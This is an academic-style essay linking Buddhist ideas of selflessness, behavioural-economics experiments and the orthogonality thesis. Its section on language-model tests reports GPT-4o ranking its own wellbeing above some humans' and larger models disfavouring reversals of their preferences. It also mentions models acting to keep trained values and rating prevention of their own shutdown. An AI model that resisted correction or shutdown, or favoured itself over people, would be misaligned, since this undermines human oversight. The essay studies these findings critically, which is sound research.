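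In *Dictating the Risk*, a comment on the experiment, Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016) argue that it gives only weak support to the claim that fairness of chances isn't enough. They object that the most relevant tasks didn't produce significantly different results, that the argument assumes people are neutral towards risk, and that the tasks differed in how much they disclosed about the dictator. But these objections don't help expected utility theory, because if people care only about the fairness of chances, the formula loses its first term, the only part that fitted the theory.

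People may also flip coins for reasons unrelated to fairness. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that a sizeable fraction of people randomise in every kind of question, even when one option is plainly better. The subjects who chose between money and a mug provide a rough check. If 6 per cent of people would flip a coin over a mug, the other person's presence accounts for about 22 of the 28 percentage points.

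Some of those people may have had a preferential gap. A subject might have two utility functions, one that gives 10 to keeping the money and 5 to sharing it, and another that gives 4 to keeping and 8 to sharing. The coin flip has an expected utility of 7.5 on the first function and 6 on the second. If the fee for flipping lowers each of these by 0.1, the flip still beats sharing on the first function and keeping on the second, so neither option is better than the flip on both. Charging for the flip rules out indifference, as Sandroni and colleagues intended, but not a preferential gap. Her preferences would then violate completeness instead of independence, and they still wouldn't have an expected-utility representation.

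Broome could reply that all these experimenters describe the outcomes too coarsely. If "I won after giving her an even chance" is a different outcome from "I won after giving her no chance", people who share the chance may still be maximising expected utility. The experiments do show that two sums of money are usually enough to describe the outcomes when nothing is left to luck, but that they are not enough for a large minority of people when luck decides.

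### Meditators and unfair offers

None of these subjects had special training in unselfishness. In 2011 Ulrich Kirk, Jonathan Downar and Read Montague published a study of experienced Buddhist meditators who played the ultimatum game. One player in this game proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Many people reject very low offers, although this costs them money.

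The study compared 26 meditators with 40 people who had never meditated. The meditators had practised for an average of nine and a half years, according to the review *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators*. They accepted more than half of the unfair offers, while the others accepted about a quarter. The difference was in the most unfair offers, those of 5 and 10 per cent of the sum, according to *Does interoceptive awareness affect the ability to regulate unfair treatment by others?*

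Someone who cares only about money would also accept an unfair offer in the ultimatum game, so the meditators' acceptance doesn't show that meditation had made them less selfish. Suppose the other player offers you 1 dollar out of 20. If your utility is your own payoff, accepting is worth 1 and rejecting is worth 0. If it is the total payoff, accepting is worth 20. You will reject the offer only if you mind the gap between the two payoffs enough, for example if you subtract a tenth of it from your own payoff, since $1 - 1.8$ is less than 0. The meditators might have been kinder than the others or just less resentful, and their choices in the game don't show which.

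Games in which people give money away have a similar limitation. *The impact of mindfulness meditation on social and moral behavior* examines whether meditation makes people care more about others or makes money matter less to them. Suppose a woman ranks divisions of money by $s + 0.25o$, where $s$ is her share and $o$ is the other person's. If meditation halves her interest in her own money, she will rank them by $0.5s + 0.25o$. If it doubles her concern for the other person, she will rank them by $s + 0.5o$. These two formulas differ only by a factor of two, so she would make the same choices in every dictator game. To find out which change had occurred, we would need a choice that involves something besides money, such as whether she will still do an hour of dull work for ten dollars.

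Kirk, Downar and Montague also scanned their subjects' brains. They proposed that meditators cope better with unfair offers because they attend to sensations in their bodies, an ability called interoception. Later findings make this doubtful. *Does interoceptive awareness affect the ability to regulate unfair treatment by others?* reports that people with better interoception found unfair offers more unfair and reported more anger at them. *People with higher interoceptive sensitivity are more altruistic* reports that people with better interoception gave more, but improving this ability didn't make people more altruistic.

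People who meditate for ten years may have been unusually calm or forgiving before they started. In *Mindfulness training increases cooperative decision making in economic exchanges*, Kirk, Gu and colleagues (2016) addressed this problem by training beginners. They found a change in the same direction, which suggests that the long-term meditators' behaviour isn't due only to who takes up meditation.

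### Two weeks of compassion

Other studies have tried to train compassion directly. Helen Weng and colleagues published the best known in 2013. *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior* explains that they randomly assigned 56 healthy adults to one of two kinds of training. Both groups practised for half an hour a day over two weeks, with recorded instructions. One group learned to picture the suffering of a loved one, themselves, a stranger and someone they were in conflict with, and to wish each of them free of it. The other group learned reappraisal, or thinking about upsetting events in a way that makes them less upsetting.

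Afterwards, everyone played a game described in *Visual Attention to Suffering After Compassion Training*. Each participant watched a player with $10 give only $1 to a player who had nothing. The participant could then spend up to $5 of her own, and each dollar she spent moved $2 from the richer player to the poorer one. People with compassion training spent $1.14 on average, and those with reappraisal training spent $0.62.

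This is nearly twice as much, but the difference is only about 50 cents. Because there were only two groups, the comparison also doesn't show whether compassion training raised giving, reappraisal lowered it, or both. Reappraisal is a little like the Stoic practice of telling oneself that a loss is not really an evil, and it might have made people less concerned about the cheated player.

The game also measures a particular kind of altruism. The participant's spending only transfers money between the other two players, so each dollar spent lowers the total by a dollar, and one of Andreoni and Miller's total-maximisers would spend nothing. Someone who wanted the two strangers to end up equal would spend 2 dollars, leaving them with 5 each. Higher spending may therefore show sympathy for the poorer player, a dislike of inequality, or a wish to punish the richer one.

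Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer (2011), in *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game*, used memory training as a more neutral comparison. Participants had a limited time to guide a character through a maze to a treasure worth half a Swiss franc. They could stop to help another player, who was looking for a different treasure in the same maze, through locked gates. People helped more after compassion training than before it, but not after memory training. Within the compassion group, those who had practised longer helped more when the other player couldn't return the favour.

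*The impact of mindfulness meditation on social and moral behavior* also describes a study in which a related practice, loving-kindness meditation, increased altruistic behaviour but not compliance with social norms. This fits Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment fairly well, since an exercise in feeling for others should strengthen sympathy but leave a sense of duty mostly unchanged.

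These studies measure how much people give, not whether their choices fit a utility function. Compassion training may change only the weights in a person's function, or it may make her less consistent, if she responds strongly to whoever is suffering in front of her and forgets about everyone else. Researchers could test this by giving trained and untrained people a series of budgets like Andreoni and Miller's and checking their choices for cycles.

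### Monks who deny the self

Buddhist monks study the doctrine that there is no lasting self beyond changing physical and mental processes. One might expect people who accept this doctrine to care less about their own survival. Shaun Nichols, Nina Strohminger, Arun Rai and Jay Garfield tested this in *Death and the Self* (2018). They surveyed Tibetan monastics, lay Buddhists from Tibet and Bhutan, Hindus and Westerners about the self, the fear of death and their willingness to give up part of their own lifespan for others.

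As expected, the monastics denied more strongly than the other groups that the self continues over time. Nichols and colleagues had predicted that people with this view would fear death less and be more generous, but the monastics feared death more than any other group. They were also the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that somebody else could live longer.

The monastics' answers fit an ordinary utility function with a large weight on their own survival. Even if they really believe that nobody continues from one year to the next, their goals still refer to themselves. It is therefore risky to infer a person's preferences from her metaphysical beliefs.

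The result has several possible explanations, however. The monastics differed from the other groups in more than doctrine, so something else in their lives may have caused their fear. Monks also hear a lot about death and the danger of a bad rebirth, which could frighten anyone who believes in it. A monk might want extra months of life for the sake of others, if he thinks further practice will make him more useful to them in later lives. The survey also asked about imagined sacrifices, and people may be more or less generous in their answers than they would be in practice.

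Buddhist teachers distinguish between agreeing that there is no self and losing the habit of clinging to one. Monks in the large Tibetan monastic universities study and debate for many years, and a monk can defend the doctrine skilfully while still clinging to a self. A direct test of how detachment affects preferences would need subjects who had lost the habit, and experimenters have no agreed way of finding them.

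## Tests of language models

Researchers who can't find awakened people to test can still test language models, which can answer thousands of questions. These programs learn from huge amounts of text, and most are then trained further to help users. One might expect a helpful assistant's values, if it has any, to favour others.

Early tests resembled the experiments with students. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT 25 budget decisions in each of several areas, including dividing money with another person, and used Afriat's index to score how consistent its choices were. Models could choose consistently in these small tasks, but a model that kept all the money every time would also get a perfect score.

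### Fitting a function to the answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a much wider range of preferences, using 500 short descriptions of possible events that they wrote, such as getting a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two events at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They put the options in both orders and, in most experiments, asked each question ten times.

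Because a model's answers vary, they fitted a formula that allows for chance. Each outcome has an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, we first calculate

$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}.$$

The probability that the model chooses $x$ is the proportion of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of $z$. If less poverty has an average utility of 1.2, a kayak has an average utility of 0.4, and both variances are 0.5, then $z$ is 0.8 and the model should choose less poverty about 79 per cent of the time.

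The formula has to fit choices between 124,750 pairs of outcomes using only two numbers for each of the 500 outcomes. It can therefore fail, unlike a utility function over complete histories, which fits any behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues found that it predicted choices better for larger and more capable models. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the quarter expected from random answers.

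Utility functions also fit the choices of newer models well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fit, and 93.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model.

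To test whether models' preferences fit expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues added gambles to the list, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. They compared the utility fitted to each gamble with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, and the difference shrank as models became more capable. The difference also shrank with capability when models had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US election roughly matched the weighted average of its utilities for each possible Democratic candidate winning.

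This test is stricter than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. The theorem's utilities come from choices between gambles, while the test's come from how often a model picks one outcome over another, and the axioms don't require the two scales to agree. A model could fail the test and still have an expected-utility representation with different numbers. It could also do well on average but violate the independence axiom where fairness matters. Gambles on money or elections don't show whether a model would rather toss a coin for the single dose of medicine in Diamond's example than give it directly to Ann or to Bob, but researchers could easily ask models about that case.

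### Whose welfare the answers favour

Mazeika and colleagues also worked out how GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, traded some people's lives against others'. For $N$ units of a good $X$, such as lives in one country, they fitted the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

Two amounts are worth the same when their curves give the same utility. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist's life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

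These ratios can make a moderate bias look extreme. Suppose two countries' curves both have $a = 0.3$. A rate of ten to one then corresponds to a difference in utility of only $0.3 \ln 10 \approx 0.69$. With variances of 0.5, the model would choose the favoured country about 75 per cent of the time when the numbers of lives were equal. That bias would still be disturbing, but it is much weaker than a firm willingness to sacrifice ten people for one.

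The logarithm also has odd consequences for an altruist. Going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. An agent that maximised the expected value of this function would rather save 10 people for certain than take an even chance of saving 1 or 90, although the gamble saves 45.5 on average. GPT-4o may not value lives this way, since the curve could instead reflect how people write about large numbers.

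In a separate comparison, GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. Mazeika and colleagues call this a degree of selfishness. But a model that favours AIs in general is not necessarily an egoist, since its preference may not depend on which AI it is. One could test this by asking several models to rank themselves and each other. If each put itself first, their goals would be self-centred, while a shared bias towards AIs would produce similar rankings. It is also unclear what a year of good-quality life would be for GPT-4o, so the question may make little sense.

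Mazeika and colleagues also tested goal preservation by asking each model about futures in which its preference between two outcomes had reversed. The larger the model, the more its answers disfavoured reversals of its strongest preferences. Gandhi's reasoning about the pill predicts this for any values, kind or unkind. Mazeika and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that current models actively resist changes, though other researchers have reported experiments in which models acted to keep their trained values.

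It is hard to say whose values such a questionnaire measures. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as different American politicians, the utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those it gave as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The same model can produce very different utility functions depending on whom it imitates. The function fitted to an ordinary chatbot may likewise describe the assistant that the model has learned to play. If the model plays that assistant nearly all the time, the assistant's preferences may matter more in practice than any others the model has.

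Mazeika and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity, and that the predictions were more accurate for larger models. This shows that the activity contains information about the utilities, but not that this information produces the model's choices. A model that only represented what people usually prefer might contain much the same information.

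### Indifference or a gap

When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between 3,000 dollars and a car, it chose whichever option came first. It always chose the money when the sum was raised to 10,000 dollars and the car when it was lowered to 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick the second option when it had no firm preference.

Models sometimes answer "A" whichever of the two options is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into an even split, and utilities fitted after this averaging predicted other choices much better than utilities fitted without it. So the order effect doesn't make the models' answers meaningless.

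But a preferential gap would produce the same pattern. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and a car, it should take the money in both orders at $3,100. If it still chooses whichever option comes first at $3,100, and also at $4,000, it looks more like the monk who can't compare teaching with nursing. The three sums in the example are too far apart to distinguish indifference from a gap. The fitted formula can't distinguish them either, because it places every outcome on one scale and treats any inconsistency in the choices as noise.

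Mazeika and colleagues claim that larger models have more complete preferences, but they measured completeness partly by how decisively a model chose. An agent that is indifferent between many things can still have complete preferences, and a forced choice produces an answer even when the model has no way to compare the options. Adding a "no preference" answer would help only a little, since both indifferent agents and agents that cannot compare the options could choose it. Researchers would also need to slightly improve one option and see whether the answer changed.

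Wording seems to be less of a problem, at least for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software problems. The models' utilities stayed highly correlated across all these changes.

The job a model is doing may matter more. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries shifts with its deployment context, the setting where people use it. The paper also fits separate utilities in each context to 50 outcomes, including stopping the model's own shutdown and replacing the model, with "no change" fixed at zero. The zero point is useful because without it we could learn that a model ranks its survival above a kayak, but not whether it would rather prevent its shutdown than leave things alone.

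### From answers to actions

A person who sincerely says she would give up a year of life for a stranger might not do it, and a model's answers may likewise differ from what it would do. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities also predict answers to other kinds of question, but it does not show that they predict what models do.

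*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between utility and behaviour, even though the fit was excellent. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain outcomes. The preferences inferred from these choices described the models' later actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated.

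In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reason before answering. Andreoni and Miller's human players cooperated at least some of the time. But a model may take its task to be scoring points, in which case its defection isn't evidence of how much it cares about others.

Models also increasingly have to work out what other people want, as Russell's household robot did. Some systems use a language model to turn a person's description of her wishes into numbers that another program acts on. Suppose a private room is worth 20 dollars more to a traveller than a shared one, and a private room with a sea view is worth 30 dollars more than one without. If one stable utility function in dollars lies behind these judgments, the room with the view must be worth 50 dollars more to her than the shared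 one. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that such a function cannot reproduce models' average judgments. A model that aimed only to serve its user could still serve her badly if its estimates of what she wants contradict each other.

### Prompts about emptiness and care

Laukkonen and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o more contemplative by adding instructions to its prompts. They tested it on 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of potentially harmful requests on subjects such as violence, hate speech and self-harm. In the emptiness prompt, they told the model to treat all beliefs and goals as provisional. In other prompts, they asked it to reflect on its prior beliefs, to monitor its own reasoning, to see no basic separation between self and other, or to put the relief of suffering first. A final prompt combined the four contemplative principles.

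| Added instructions | Mean score out of 100 | Gain | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | – | – |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 | 0.33 |
| Reflection on prior beliefs | 68.9 | 9.4 | 0.58 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 | 0.62 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 | 0.72 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 | 0.77 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 | 0.96 |

The effect size is the gain divided by the typical spread of the scores. Laukkonen and colleagues report the last effect size, and the others can be calculated from their means and standard deviations. Every gain was statistically significant except the one for emptiness, which was smaller. All the conditions used the same 100 requests, so comparing the answers request by request might have shown that gain to be significant too.

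The main difficulty is that half the score rewarded qualities close to those the combined prompt had requested. The prompt asks for compassion and for honesty about uncertainty. GPT-4o also did the scoring, with 40 per cent of the score for depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance, and another 10 per cent for acknowledging uncertainty. An average improvement of 31 points on these criteria would be enough to produce the whole gain, even if the answers became no less harmful.

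Some answers changed in substance. When asked for the easiest way to attack someone's moral character, GPT-4o without extra instructions suggested drawing attention to the person's unethical actions and added a caution. With the combined prompt, it recommended respectful dialogue instead. When a man wanted psychological tricks to stop his girlfriend from leaving him, GPT-4o refused to help even without the extra instructions.

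The experiment also had no comparison prompt of similar length that simply told the model to think carefully about harm, so it can't show that Buddhist ideas made the difference. The emptiness prompt did worst, which fits the suspicion that loosening an agent's goals doesn't make it kinder unless it also cares about someone. But the scoring favoured empathy, which gave a prompt about care an advantage.

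Even if a prompt about compassion really changes GPT-4o's behaviour, it might not change its values. GPT-4o may treat the prompt as information about what the user would like, as Russell's robot treats news about its owner's letters. To test this, one could fit GPT-4o's utilities with and without the prompt, then check whether the difference lasts after the prompt is removed.

Games offer another test, since we can count what a player gives away without rating its prose. Phelps (2025) assigned GPT-3.5 roles such as a selfless philanthropist or a ruthless equities trader before it played the dictator game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and predicted that it would play according to its role. If a model can be a philanthropist in one conversation and a ruthless trader in the next, we can't infer its final goals from either role.

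### Training a character

Training can have a longer-lasting effect on a model's answers than a prompt can. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly and trained a small Llama model on the assembly's preferences, using about 10,000 questions. On new questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. But on open-ended questions, it chose its highest-utility option 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent before the training.

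Developers also state what character they want a model to have. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. It also encourages Claude not to assume that human ideas about selfhood and continuity apply to it. The constitution is evidence only of what Anthropic intends. If Claude gave its own survival a low rating on a questionnaire, it might be indifferent to survival, or it might only have learned how its developers want it to answer.

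## Does greater intelligence lead to selflessness?

If an intelligent agent can pursue any goal we can write as a utility function, it can pursue a selfless one. *General purpose intelligence* argues for this using AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the actions with the highest expected utility. AIXI works with any utility function, but it needs unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it. The essay then imagines asking such an agent to design a smaller program that could run in our world and serve the same goal as well as possible. Anyone who thinks that no highly intelligent program could aim at the awakening of all beings has to claim that even AIXI would fail to design one.

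A program's goal can change without any change in its intelligence. Suppose a planning program predicts that three responses to an earthquake would save 10, 40 and 55 people. If its utility function is the number of people saved, it chooses the plan that saves 55. If we put a minus sign in front of that function, it chooses the plan that saves 10. It predicts outcomes and searches through the plans equally well in both cases.

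Some selfless agents have no expected-utility representation, such as the altruist who would rather toss a coin for the medicine, or the monk who can't compare teaching with nursing. They aren't counterexamples to the orthogonality thesis, which concerns final goals of any form. A planner could score plans by the monk's two functions and reject any plan that another beats on both. Bostrom even allows for minds with nothing like human beliefs or desires. Refuting the thesis requires showing that intelligence interferes with having certain goals, as several writers have tried to do for egoism.

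### Seeing through the self

The online essay *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis* claims that a superintelligence would find egoism indefensible. It argues that a person at sixty is related to their twenty-year-old self in the same way as any other organism is, so there is no logical basis for favouring one's own viewpoint. According to the essay, a superintelligence would easily see this and would then have to consider the valid preferences of every sentient creature. The essay holds that good and bad feelings are the only values such different creatures share.

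A commenter restated the argument in five steps, which the essay's author accepted with a small change of wording:

1. Pleasure and pain motivate us by their nature.
2. Everything else that people want is a vehicle for pleasure or for avoiding pain.
3. Someone who reflects on her desires will therefore aim at her own pleasure.
4. But no lasting ego exists, so she can't defend the word "own".
5. She is left with the aim of making everyone's feelings as good as possible.

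The commenter doubted the second step because people want things other than pleasure, and programmers already write programs whose preferences concern a model of the world and involve nothing like pleasure. Another commenter objected to the fourth step, pointing out that logic gives no basis for *not* favouring one's own viewpoint either. One answer is that nobody should believe without evidence that he matters more than other people. But an egoist doesn't need that belief. He can agree that a stranger's toothache is objectively as important as his own and still want only to be rid of his own.

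The philosopher David Pearce has put a similar view in evolutionary terms. He argues that an "egocentric illusion" helped our ancestors survive on the savannah, and he expects our superintelligent descendants to outgrow it, much as science has corrected some of our other biases. A critic replied that agents who look after themselves may keep gathering more resources than impartial agents, in which case the pressures that produced the bias will continue. Pearce conceded that seeing other perspectives doesn't guarantee acting on them. For example, people have become more concerned about animals while factory farming has kept growing.

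Pearce also limited his claim to minds that feel pleasure and pain. He thinks the orthogonality thesis is most likely true if a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible. This is a large concession, because a paperclip maximiser isn't an egoist. Its utility function counts paperclips, whoever makes them, and doesn't include the program, so even a perfect argument against egoism wouldn't change its goal.

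Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher who writes about AI from a Buddhist viewpoint, holds that a fully intelligent machine would also be ethically perfect. This need not conflict with Bostrom's thesis, because Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a narrower sense. A machine that planned brilliantly and cared about nobody would not meet Hongladarom's standard, but that would not make it less dangerous.

### Care as a measure of intelligence

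*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) connects intelligence and compassion through its definitions. It uses "stress" to mean the gap between how things are and how they would ideally be, and suggests the word as a translation of the Buddhist term *duḥkha*, usually translated as "suffering". It defines care as concern to relieve stress, and intelligence as the degree to which an agent can identify stress and seek relief from it.

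Doctor and colleagues compare agents by how far their goals can extend in space and time. A bacterium can try to manage the sugar around it. A dog probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months, while people can have goals that extend beyond their own deaths. The bodhisattva vow is the limiting case, because someone who promises to help every being, wherever and whenever it lives, has a goal of infinite extent. They infer that infinite care is linked to infinite intelligence.

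But having a larger goal is different from being better at achieving it. Taking the vow doesn't immediately make someone better at planning, and Doctor and colleagues agree that she probably won't notice any change. The vow may make her more capable over the years, since it gives her new reasons to learn medicine or languages. However, a paperclip maximiser also has endless reasons to learn, because its goal is to have paperclips everywhere its influence could ever reach.

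Doctor and colleagues use an example from biology to show how concern might spread. Some cells share signals through direct channels, so a cell that receives an injury signal can't tell whether it or its neighbour was hurt. The cells then cooperate. In the paper's account, the self has grown rather than become less selfish. This depends on how the cells are connected, though. A torturer may understand his victim's pain very well because he doesn't feel it as his own.

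Doctor and colleagues also consider a harder case, Māra, the "Buddhist devil", who tries to prevent beings from awakening. Māra wants nothing for himself and his attention extends to every being, so he is as unselfish as a bodhisattva. They answer that he only wants to keep things as they are, so he needs to measure and change the world less than a bodhisattva, who seeks endless transformation.

Māra's job is harder than that suggests. To keep beings from awakening, he has to anticipate every new way of teaching them that bodhisattvas invent. A chess player who only wants to avoid losing has to see as far ahead as an opponent who wants to win. If a bodhisattva's utility is the number of beings who awaken, Māra's is the same function with a minus sign, as in the earthquake example. *General purpose intelligence* proposes a similar "anti-agent", whose only goal is to thwart another agent, as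 one way to extend the range of goals people could give machines.

### Suffering without an owner

Doctor and colleagues report the traditional Buddhist claim that recognising the absence of a lasting self undermines selfish action. *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis* also argues from a fact about selves to concern for everyone. Śāntideva, an Indian monk of the late seventh to mid-eighth century, gives the classic argument for this inference in the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a Sanskrit poem about the bodhisattva's way of life.

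The poem survives in a version of about 700 verses and a longer one of about a thousand. Garfield, Jenkins and Priest (2014) say the passages on ownerless suffering appear to be later additions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śāntideva* suggests that Śāntideva probably added the extra verses himself, though another author may have.

Śāntideva makes the argument in verses 90 to 103 of the eighth chapter. He first asks the reader to protect others as she protects herself, because everyone equally wants happiness and fears pain. She might object that other people's pain doesn't hurt her. He replies that her future pain doesn't hurt her now either, and that whoever is reborn after her death won't be the same person, yet she looks after that person's welfare. He also asks why the hand protects the foot if whoever feels a pain should be the one to deal with it.

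The last three verses draw the general conclusion. Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, quotes a translation in which Śāntideva writes: "All sufferings are without an owner, because they are not different." We can set out the reasoning as follows:

1. A person is a collection of changing parts, like an army, and collections aren't ultimately real.
2. Sufferings are real, so they exist without owners.
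3. Without owners, nothing sets my suffering apart from anyone else's.
4. Therefore we should either remove all suffering or remove none.
5. Everyone agrees that suffering should be removed, so we should remove all of it.

Śāntideva treats sufferings as ultimately real, which is odd because his own school, Madhyamaka, holds that nothing is. Harris follows Mark Siderits in thinking that Śāntideva borrows this premise from his Abhidharma opponents, who believed in momentary mental events but not in persons. On this reading, he is showing them that their own view commits them to altruism.

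Paul Williams objected in *Altruism and Reality* (1998) that selfishness doesn't need a real self. To put myself before someone else, I only have to be able to tell us apart, and ordinary differences are enough for that. Similarly, an operating system gives each running program a number, and program 17 could have a utility function that counts only what happens to program 17, without any belief that the number refers to a soul.

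Williams concluded that the argument works only if Śāntideva denies that persons exist even in the everyday sense. That would be disastrous for a bodhisattva, because those who take vows and help each other are persons in this sense. Harris finds this reading implausible, since Śāntideva talks to and about everyday persons throughout the poem.

Barbra Clayton's interpretation avoids the problem by comparing the verses to an argument against discrimination. Someone who treats two groups differently should be able to point to a relevant difference between them. If I were really identical to my future self, that might justify favouring him over a stranger. Without a lasting self, the identity is only a convention, so I have to find another justification or stop favouring him.

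Clayton's version asks for consistency. Let $w_F$ be the weight that an agent gives to its own future suffering and $w_O$ the weight that it gives to other people's. If the argument succeeds, it shows that

$$w_F = w_O.$$

An altruist satisfies this equation by setting both weights to 1. Someone who has stopped caring about the future also satisfies it, with both weights at 0, as does an agent that wants everyone to suffer, including its own future self, with both at −1. Śāntideva therefore needs a further premise to get from equal concern to compassion.

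Harris argues that a person might stop caring about the future altogether. If the reader replies that she is closely connected to her future self by memory and causation, those connections also give her a reason to favour that self over strangers. If she says the connections don't matter, it is unclear why she should care about anyone's future, including her own. Derek Parfit considered a similar choice in his work on personal identity. He thought one could defend either the view that we have no special reason to care about our own futures or the view that we still do.

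Śāntideva anticipates the objection and answers that everyone agrees suffering should be removed. Harris replies that common sense supports two principles: we should help others when this isn't too demanding, and we may give our own welfare some priority. Śāntideva uses the doctrine of no-self to undermine the permission to favour ourselves. But people may want to relieve suffering partly because they think it belongs to lasting persons. If so, the doctrine also undermines the principle of helping others, and Śāntideva can't simply keep one intuition and reject the other.

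*The Reality of Altruism* (Siderits 2000), a review of Williams's book, offers a defence that explains ordinary self-concern as a useful division of labour. I am well placed to prevent my own gum disease, so there will be less pain overall if I think of my future body as mine and brush its teeth. Treating a series of mental and physical events as one person is a convention that helps to reduce pain. When I could prevent more pain by helping somebody else, the convention no longer serves that purpose and I should help them.

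Williams replied that, according to Buddhists, thinking of ourselves as persons causes suffering. Harris thinks this can be answered, since a person can use the convention of personhood without clinging to it. His main doubt is whether pain without an owner gives anyone a reason to act. He imagines a world of flashes of suffering unconnected to any other mental events, and has no intuition about whether he should remove them.

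Many people would say that this world would be better without the flashes. They already think that pain is bad because of how it feels, whoever has it, so they can accept Siderits's argument. The no-self view might then persuade them to stop making exceptions for themselves. But the argument extends a concern they already had, so it would not move an agent without that concern.

Harris suggests that the verses may describe a meditation rather than a proof. A person could practise thinking of pains as ownerless and become kinder, just as compassion training made some people more generous. If so, the practice would be valuable even if the argument is invalid. But a superintelligence would then become compassionate only if it did the practice and the practice worked on minds like its own.

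### Understanding morality without caring about it

Suppose Śāntideva's argument is sound, and any fully rational agent would accept its conclusion and act on it. Bostrom replies that the orthogonality thesis could still be true, because an agent might be excellent at reasoning about means while lacking whatever else full rationality requires. It might also have other desires strong enough to override what it learned. He notes that the thesis doesn't depend on David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, though that view would support it.

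Some philosophers doubt that intelligence can be cleanly separated from moral ability. In 2020 Peter Railton suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other, partly because psychopaths also have cognitive deficits. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that if people can ask whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence should be able to as well, and it would see that paperclips aren't worth pursuing single-mindedly.

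Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that the thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning. A paperclip maximiser might write the world's best ethics papers and still have no motive to follow them, because giving up its goal would usually lead to fewer paperclips. Miller and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by imagining that such a machine is about to turn you into paperclips but lets you argue for your life. You could point out an arithmetical mistake, but otherwise it would care only about reasons why sparing you would produce more paperclips.

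Śāntideva's verses wouldn't make the machine selfless. It could agree that suffering has no owner and that all suffering deserves equal treatment without changing its behavior, because it already gives everyone's suffering the same weight of zero.

One might object to Dung that people do revise their final goals after thinking about them. He suggests that people's true final goals may be closer to basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise, and adds that human and artificial minds may differ in this respect. Southan, Ward and Semler raised a more recent challenge in 2025, arguing that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. If they are right, a superintelligence might abandon paperclips without making a mistake, but their argument gives it no reason to adopt compassion rather than some other goal, such as making thumbtacks.

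Dung also examines an argument by Olle Häggström that combines three claims: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), we can know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it (internalism). A superintelligence would know the moral truths, so it seems to follow that it would be motivated to act on them. Moral realism and internalism are disputed, but both have considerable support. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism.

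Dung answers that internalism concerns what we should call a sincere moral judgment. An internalist won't deny that a professor could give excellent moral advice and be completely unmoved by it. She will say that he isn't making genuine moral judgments, perhaps because he uses "ought" without fully meaning it. Similarly, if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, internalism implies only that it wasn't sincere.

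Buddhists face a similar choice about what counts as understanding no-self. If understanding requires an end to clinging, a machine could win every debate about the doctrine without understanding it. If skill in debate is enough, understanding doesn't guarantee selflessness, as the Tibetan monastics who denied the self but still feared death seem to show.

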